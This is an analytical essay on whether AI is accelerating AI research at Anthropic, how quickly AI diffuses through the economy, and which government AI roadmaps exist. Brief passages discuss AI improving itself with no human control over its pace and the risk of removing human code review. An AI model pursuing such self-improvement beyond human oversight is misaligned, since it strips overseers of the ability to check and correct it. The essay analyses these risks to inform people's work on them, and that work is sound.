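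Zvi is probably right that they rule out a single jump at Anthropic, but mixing released and unreleased models could distort the trend. If analysts date unreleased models by the end of their training but older models by their release, perhaps three months later, the newest models would appear three months early, and a steady pace could look about a quarter faster over a single year. METR's data include one older unreleased model, from 2022, which is not enough to rule this out. An error of that size could not explain all of the 1.9 figure, but it could explain much of the difference between 1.4 and no acceleration.

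### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, then without AI it would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

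METR is confident that more computing power did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Developers have usually improved their models by training them with more compute, but many other explanations remain, such as a run of good ideas or better training data. METR says interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though it finds them hard to interpret.

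Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. They also described "signs of life" in autonomous work, but METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace doubled while people were still doing the most important work, so a company can speed up considerably without anything close to full automation.

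METR (2026) had already raised this point in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### What the company figures measure

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence from inside companies is needed. Such evidence now exists, but the best-known figures do not measure the speed of research.

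The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much it speeds up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one figure, while a headline in The Decoder puts the share at over 90%. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much code as before, and Claude added four times that amount for tools that nobody had previously thought worth building, Claude's share would be 80%, but research might be no faster.

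In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Some of this extra work is surely valuable, but it isn't a speedup of work they would have done anyway.

The same difficulty affects the share of research that Claude leads. Even if people would have done all of that 26% anyway, and Claude now did it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from Claude's help with projects that people still lead, which the index does not count.

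Staff estimates of their own productivity come closest to measuring speed, and they are also the most dramatic. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

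### Bottleneck arithmetic

A person can become 12 times as productive while the company only doubles its pace, because some of the work does not speed up. A project might need 50 days of coding and analysis and 50 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take 50 days, which is only twice as fast.

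Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it has a simple formula:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that AI cannot shorten, and k is how many times faster AI makes everything else.

| Share of time AI cannot shorten | Rest twice as fast | Rest ten times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
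| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Under the formula, the 12-fold staff estimate and METR's twofold company estimate are consistent if AI cannot shorten about 45% of the work. That share is not a measurement, and the staff estimate may be badly wrong, but the calculation shows how little the rise in staff estimates would matter. With the same 45%, if staff went from six times to 12 times as productive, the company's pace would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 times its pace without AI. That is an increase of only 9%, even though staff would feel that their work had changed completely since the spring.

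The Next Web reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

However, the formula treats a project as a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out some ways around a bottleneck. A team with few chips but plenty of cheap AI labour can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The 45% can also shrink as models learn to do more. It is worrying that the easiest way for a company to remove the review bottleneck is to stop having people check the code.

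### The developer trial

A well-known randomised trial, which METR ran in early 2025, gives reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. According to METR's summary, which 3Blue1Brown reproduces, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts expected 38% to 39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

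The developers in the trial used models from before mid-2025, so its tools are now out of date. METR began a follow-up experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) no longer trust its data, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so the results without them would understate how useful the tools are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Finally, it was hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once.

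Only the original trial's lesson about self-reports still holds, and it is more limited than people sometimes suppose. The developers believed that tasks took 80% of the usual time when they took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their 12-fold gain becomes eightfold. Going from individual gains to the company's overall gain reduces the figure far more.

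METR has questioned evidence on both sides. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to support the claim that its models were nowhere near automating research. METR replied that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

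### When the loop sustains itself

Faster research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because research also gets harder as researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With a fixed number of people and chips, and no help from AI, the next two doublings take 18 and 27 months.

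Now suppose each doubling also speeds up research by some factor. The time for the next doubling is the time for the last one, multiplied by 1.5 and divided by that factor.

| Each doubling makes research faster by a factor of | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
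| 2 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The loop sustains itself only in the last row, where AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Each doubling there takes a quarter less time than the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months. No real technology can double infinitely often in four years, so the pattern would have to break before then, but a great deal could happen first.

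In the row for 1.2, AI speeds up research at every step, but progress still slows down. A laboratory in that position could truthfully report large gains from AI while its feedback loop was dying out. Real companies also keep adding staff and chips, which can hold the doubling time steady or shorten it without any help from AI.

METR's central estimate, that research now runs at twice its old pace, describes how much AI helps today. It therefore does not show whether Anthropic has a self-sustaining loop, which depends on how much more the next model will help and how much harder the next improvement will be. In the bottleneck example, doubling staff productivity made the company only 1.09 times as fast, and almost any rise in difficulty would cancel that gain. For the loop to sustain itself, AI has to keep reducing the share of work that it cannot shorten. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham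 discuss a formal model of these feedback effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note that METR published in July 2026.

In the assessment's most worrying finding, METR saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside readers can't tell whether the bottlenecks are absent or just further off.

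Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. The trend might stall, which the company thinks unlikely. Efficiency might keep rising while people decide the direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might improve itself with no human control over the pace. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario.

It would be hard to notice a company moving from the middle path to full self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an "intelligence explosion" in advance. One reason may be that a steady pace and a runaway loop differ by only three months at the second doubling in the table, and a handful of tasks on METR's time-horizon chart can shift an estimate by that much.

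### The early-warning threshold and the redactions

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside Anthropic's assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have passed the point its own policy describes as "dramatic acceleration".

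Anthropic told the public less than it told METR. In its public August report, it wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are defensible given the uncertainty, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than Anthropic itself did.

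The November assessment has a similar problem on a larger scale. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

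METR's independence therefore matters more than usual. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. None of this is a strong reason to think METR's conclusion is wrong, but outsiders cannot check whether another team would have reached it.

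Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publicly explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help rivals go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

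McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide methods, but a weaker reason to hide every measure of their effect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would reveal much less. One is the capital share of research spending, which should rise as companies spend relatively more on computers and less on people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

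## Diffusion: how fast AI is taken into use

Even if Anthropic builds a model in half the usual time, the model has no effect on a hospital until someone there uses it. Diffusion happens in stages, and people who disagree about its speed are often talking about different stages.

At an insurance company, for example, staff have access to AI once their office software includes a chatbot. Trial begins when a few claims handlers ask it to summarise a long file, and use becomes routine when most handlers do so every day. Even then, the company has the same forms, queues and departments. Reorganised work comes last, when managers rebuild the claims process around the tool. They might let AI settle simple claims within an hour and move experienced handlers to disputed ones. They would then need a new way to train beginners, who used to learn on the simple claims.

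Access to new technology used to come slowly too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s many people waited years for home computers to become affordable, and by then had often practised using the internet at work. OpenAI can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because the later stages still take time. It feels much faster because everyone has to decide immediately whether to use each new tool.

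Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Surveys can also hide how limited the use of AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

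### Factory electrification and the J-curve

Economists' favourite example of late reorganisation is the electric motor. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained very little. Much larger gains came from giving every machine its own small motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work.

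*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Giving each machine its own motor took decades, although the idea seems obvious in hindsight, as Newport remarks in *On the Dynamo and Email*. An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, and the new factory layout often required a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the gains to the years after the First World War, when productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly.

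Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a general account of such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a month. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work around a new tool, so output falls to 90. The firm has invested in something valuable, but official statistics largely leave out investment in new processes and retrained staff, so they show a 10% fall in productivity. If the redesign later allows the same 100 workers to make 120 units, measured productivity is 20% higher than at the start. The title refers to the shape of this dip and rise on a chart.

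But a technology that never pays off produces the same dip. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that AI's lack of effect on the whole economy fits both slow integration and the early part of a J-curve. The economist Paul Krugman also thinks that commentators rely too much on the example of electrification. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technology did not drive, and to the boom from information technology. That second boom ended disappointingly early, so a late payoff from AI could also be short.

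### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* applies the lesson of electrification to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how new methods lead to useful products, then to early users, and finally to changes in organisations and laws. Each step takes time because products have to become reliable, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change their rules. Presenting the essay at a World Bank conference, Narayanan pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

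Narayanan's other example was radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, although Narayanan knows of no specific ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

In their September 2025 defence of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if models improve rapidly, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough would show whether they are right. They also don't think self-improving AI would remove the obstacles to adoption, since many of these lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and a better model would not by itself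 change that. In a footnote, however, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation, STABL. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. But they now list the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the original essay barely discussed, among the things that need better evidence.

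Narayanan and Kapoor call their causal chain a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and they are right that few people would dispute it. Their timescale is a much stronger claim. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that AI's effects will take "decades, not months or years" (transcript published by Mounk as *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). This timescale doesn't follow from the chain alone, because a four-step process could take four years or 40 years.

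Estimates of how fast AI is adopted vary widely by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. In healthcare, a system that matches doctors' accuracy in studies often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. Experts expect self-driving vehicles to still have a limited role in 2030.

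AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that future systems could adapt to an organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Earlier technologies could not do this. Electric motors, for example, could not help redesign the factories that used them. For now, AI companies still rely on people for this work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI's engineers work directly with farmers and the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their needs.

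Rapid progress can even delay adoption. If rebuilding a process around AI costs $10 million today but will cost $5 million next year, a firm that would save $3 million a year from the change does better to wait a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models this choice, finds that neither moving faster nor moving slower is better as a general rule. Early commitment makes sense when the immediate gains are large and the new system can absorb later improvements. Otherwise a firm may do better to run small trials whose lessons will be useful whichever model comes next. Adoption figures therefore can't show whether a company with dozens of pilots is preparing well or just putting off a decision.

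### What adoption surveys count

Anthropic (2025) argues that AI adoption is unusually fast. It reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. The 40% comes from a Gallup poll that counted anyone who used AI in their job at least a few times a year, and only 8% of employees used it daily.

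Surveys of firms differ in what they count as AI use. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses the US Census Bureau's figures, and *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, presents the consultancy McKinsey's own survey.

| Who the survey covers | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US employees (Gallup) | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 40% in 2025 |
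| US firms (Census Bureau) | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18%, then 22% eight months later |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion (McKinsey) | Scaling AI agents | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 |
| Companies (McKinsey) | Any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax | 37% in 2026, flat on the year before |

The Census figure is lower than Gallup's partly because it gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank. An earlier version of the Census question covered only AI used to produce goods or services and got fewer yeses, so joining the two series would create a false jump. Under the current wording, adoption is rising by half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in about 2031. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this is only a rough guide, but it is far slower than the progress shown in the capability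 charts.

McKinsey's figures suggest that large companies have moved quickly from trying AI agents to expanding their use, while the share that see any effect on profit, however small, has not changed. The J-curve predicts this pattern for firms that are still paying for reorganisation, but weak products would also produce it.

The share of work hours in which people use AI shows how deeply it has entered their work better than the number of users does. According to Narayanan's World Bank slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it assists only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours implies that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive, so the total gain is small mainly because AI assists so few hours. These numbers date from 2025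 or earlier, and hours of use may since have become a poorer measure because of agents that work unattended.

ChatGPT's user count is the most common evidence for rapid diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the chart of its first 100 million users because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are useless until your friends join, and with services that began by invitation. They also say it then took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That was a reasonable sign of slowing at the time, but growth picked up again, and Altman put the number of weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. A weekly user may have asked for only one recipe, so the count is strong evidence that people have access to ChatGPT and have tried it, but weak evidence of later stages of adoption.

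AI use is also very uneven. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI. Anthropic finds that early use is concentrated in a few regions and kinds of task, as it was with earlier technologies.

### More code, but not much more software

AI has spread furthest in programming, so programming offers the best early evidence on whether routine use produces more of what people want. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared how much coding developers did with how much software they released and how often people downloaded it.

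MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of the loss happens inside the firm. As at Anthropic, extra code can pile up waiting for review, and some of it goes into projects that nobody had thought worth doing before. People still have to decide what to build and fix what the new code breaks. Outside the firm, customers have limited time and attention, and someone who already uses one budgeting app has little use for a second.

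Competition can also cancel out productivity gains. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many arguments, each has to answer twice as many, and the court is no closer to a just result. They also argue that earlier software sped up much of what computers can easily speed up, so AI often improves steps that were not slowing the work down.

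The findings show that a rise in one developer's output is a poor estimate of how much more customers receive. They don't show that the extra code is worthless, because releases and downloads are also imperfect measures of value. A company may write software for its own use and never release it, or put ten improvements into one update.

### Young workers

AI could affect employment before firms reorganise work, because a firm can stop hiring beginners much more easily than it can redesign a department. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford study this with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

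The 19% is a relative gap and doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11% while employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, the gap would be 19%. Much of it could come from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

Using the Current Population Survey, a monthly Census Bureau survey of households, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the mix of jobs in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The jobs of recent graduates had begun to differ slightly more from those of older graduates, but a weak job market could also have caused this.

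Both findings can be true. The household survey reaches about 60,000 homes a month, so it includes few 22-year-old programmers. ADP's records cover millions of workers, but its customers are not a random sample of employers. The Yale analysis dates from October 2025 and looked at the whole workforce, so it is weak evidence about a narrow group in 2026. The larger uncertainty is about cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in technology. The Stanford economists compare workers within the same firm to reduce this problem, but a firm under pressure may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

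### When slow adoption offers no protection

AI can cause harm even when its average use is low. In October 2026, according to Torreggiani and colleagues, an open-source AI tool for testing computer security exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions. None of the institutions had to adopt the tool for this to happen. Similarly, a handful of companies can use AI to speed up their own AI research while the rest of the economy barely changes.

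Slow diffusion can make such attacks worse. An attacker can switch to a better model the day it comes out, but a hospital has to test a security fix before installing it on machines that keep patients alive. *AGI is not a milestone*, another essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that people confuse a system's capabilities with power in the world. That distinction matters for running an economy or winning a war, which require supplies, allies and institutions, but stealing a customer database requires much less.

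Adoption can also be slow for years and then sudden. Models keep improving while organisations hesitate, so unused capability accumulates, and a small change may bring it into use. For example, hardly anyone chose the "thinking" models for nearly a year, but their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting a model automatically. American factories likewise waited decades for electrification to produce a productivity boom, which then came within a few years.

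Competition could also make whole industries adopt AI quickly after years of slow uptake. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that his own bank has yet to offer a reliable chatbot. But Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology sector. If this gives a few banks much better chatbots, Rajan expects pressure on all the others to follow, which would put customer-service jobs at risk. Officials who had assumed that adoption would stay slow would then have very little time to prepare.

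oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, puts a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if AI's effects are gradual at first, she argues, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that one popular feature or one better chatbot is still a long way from reorganised work, and that GPT-5's model switcher changed a setting that users never had to learn. That is a good reply for tasks where a new tool simply takes the place of an old one, but it offers little comfort to call-centre staff, whose employer may be able to replace them without redesigning much else.

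The view that AI will spread slowly is most reliable where a use needs the agreement of many people, changes to law or buildings, or proof of safety, as in surgery, courts and air traffic control. It is least reliable where one person or company can act alone, entirely in software and without approval. A single ministry may have five years to work out how AI should help decide benefit claims, but only a few weeks to protect the claimants' records from an attacker using the same model.

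## Roadmaps: what counts as one, and which plans exist

A ministry can protect its records within a few weeks only if somebody has already decided who will do the work and who will pay for it. A roadmap makes such decisions in advance. Governments use the word loosely, though, so the complaint that nobody has a roadmap for AI means little until we know what would count as one. A full roadmap has five things:

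1. steps with dates, or with conditions that set them off
2. a body responsible for carrying them out
3. money and staff
4. measures of success
5. a rule for revising the plan when AI capabilities change

Unlike a plan for a new railway, a plan for AI needs a rule for when to reconsider it, because AI models become much more capable while the plan is being carried out. The rule could be as simple as a review every six months, or one whenever a model passes an agreed test.

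One small British project has most of these features. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is paying for an AI tool to help local councils handle applications for permission to build. According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a January progress review, the department advertised the contract in November 2025, planned regional trials by May 2026 and wants the tool ready for national use in 2027. It hopes at first to halve the time taken by the simplest applications. But DSIT gives no error rate at which it would stop the trials, and no procedure for switching to a much better model halfway through.

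Several other kinds of document can be mistaken for roadmaps. A set of principles describes good conduct without assigning any work. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes all four but gives no steps for putting them into practice. A national strategy sets a direction, as China's 2017 AI plan did with its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

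A forecast predicts what will happen but does not propose what anyone should do about it. Rosman's article in Daily Maverick cites one from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that expects AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

A law can create duties without supplying the means to carry them out. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but a hospital could meet that deadline without knowing how to treat patients while its computers are down.

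Company safety frameworks are sometimes closer to roadmaps than government documents are, because they contain conditional steps, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. However, each framework covers only one company's models, so schools, courts and benefit offices still have to make their own plans.

### Five plans against the five tests

Britain adopted the 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan that July. In August, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan, available in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The European Commission followed with its Apply AI strategy in October. Estonia's AI Leap is a much smaller programme to bring AI into upper-secondary schools.

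| Plan | Dated or conditional steps | Responsible body | Money and staff | Measures of success | Rule for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI Plus | Goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | National Development and Reform Commission coordinates | Support promised, no sums | Use of smart devices and agents above 70%, then above 90% | None |
| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan | Dates for many actions | DSIT, with special units for some programmes | Sums for most large programmes | Actions completed, plus targets for skills and computing power | Progress review after a year, but no rule |
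| US, AI Action Plan | Over 90 actions, mostly undated | Lead agencies for many actions | None in the plan, some later | No overall targets | None |
| EU, Apply AI | Some dated actions | European Commission | About €1 billion from existing programmes | Wider EU target for firms' use of AI, cloud or big data by 2030 | Monitoring, but no set trigger |
| Estonia, AI Leap | School intakes in 2025 and 2026 | A dedicated foundation | Public and private money | Pupils and teachers taking part | Room to adjust between intakes |

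An empty cell means that the document doesn't cover that item. The government may have covered it elsewhere, in a budget, a law or an order.

*White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the American plan as a set of nonbinding policy goals. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. Much of the action has come through separate decisions. In July 2026, a year after the plan, the administration committed more than $5 billion across at least 15 agencies to the Genesis Mission, which brings AI into scientific research, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

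Congress has held hearings on the plan, including one in the Senate in September 2025 and one in the House in January 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified at both, and the government's page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, links to his testimony. He is one of the plan's three signatories, so his testimony can't replace an independent count of what agencies have finished.

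Estonia's programme is the easiest of the five to check. AI Leap began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils, and its organisers planned to add vocational schools the following year. At that size, they can specify which classes will get the tools and who will train the teachers. The programme offers no help to the pupils' parents if their jobs change, since that was never its purpose.

### What China's targets measure

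China's AI Plus plan is the strongest counterexample to the claim that governments have no roadmap. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. It assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, and tells every region and ministry to adapt the plan to local conditions.

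More detailed plans have followed. The manufacturing plan, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" and for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. CSET has also translated plans for energy and education. The United States Studies Centre places AI Plus in a longer series of policies that began with the 2017 plan. This is a sustained effort with numerical targets, deadlines and an agency in charge, so it is false that no roadmaps exist.

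The 70% target is hard to interpret because the State Council doesn't define the penetration rate. It could be a share of people, households, firms or devices sold. The plan's list of smart devices includes AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables. Suppose that 75 people in 100 own a phone with a built-in assistant, but only five use an agent in their work. China would have met the target if either counts, but would be far below it if only agents count. If owning a device counts, a country could reach 70% mainly through routine purchases, such as the new phones people buy every few years, with little change to how its offices and factories are organised.

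The State Council also promises more public funding and "patient capital" but gives no sums. Since it leaves so much to regions and ministries, the sums may appear in their budgets.

The lack of a revision rule is more serious, because a target for use only encourages more use. If researchers found a dangerous security flaw in a popular agent in late 2027, with the penetration rate at 68%, a local official whose superiors judge him on reaching 70% would have a reason to keep installing the agent. The State Council calls for risk warnings and emergency response systems, which might catch the flaw, but it doesn't say whether a warning would suspend the target.

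### Britain's progress reviews

Britain's plan has an unusually detailed public record, including a dashboard that tracks each action. By January 2026, DSIT counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Li is more dismissive in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, calling the response to the anniversary "a predictable flurry of reassurance".

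A count of finished actions gives every action the same weight and depends on what counts as finished. For example, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres benefit from reforms to planning and energy access. DSIT presents the designations as an achievement, but also lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

The plan's numerical targets vary in quality, but the one for computing power is clear, and anyone can check progress towards it. The UK government's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) puts British AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. Capacity would have to grow by about 80% a year from 2025 to reach that target.

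The government's skills target, to train 10 million workers by 2030, is weaker. The government reports that its partners have delivered over a million courses, but one worker may take four short courses, so the number of people trained could be far lower. Neither number measures whether the training helped anyone do a job or keep one.

In October 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, also found shortcomings in several of the government's AI initiatives, including the Action Plan, and warned that a lack of skills was holding back adoption, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025).

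In May 2026 DSIT wrote to the committee that it would miss its deadlines for five recommendations from an earlier report on AI in government. It blamed limited resources and a reorganisation, according to the summary of the letter in Beyond the Vote (2026). One of the five, measuring the cost of the government's outdated computer systems, slipped from January to autumn 2026. If AI time horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they have recently, they will double twice during that delay.

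Responsibility for AI policy has also been unclear. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, recommended that ministers appoint a single lead for policy on AI sovereignty. It warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology (letter reported in Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026). A month later Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This ought to help, because a prime minister can settle disputes between departments, but the committee still needs a programme of work.

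More plans are coming, but some are not binding. In June, independent "AI Champions" published adoption plans for six industries, collected in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). These plans are recommendations to government, industry and workers, and they become steps in a roadmap only when someone with a budget agrees to carry them out.

### Jobs, liability, failures and stronger systems

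All five plans mainly aim to increase the use of AI and do much less to prepare for what might go wrong if they succeed.

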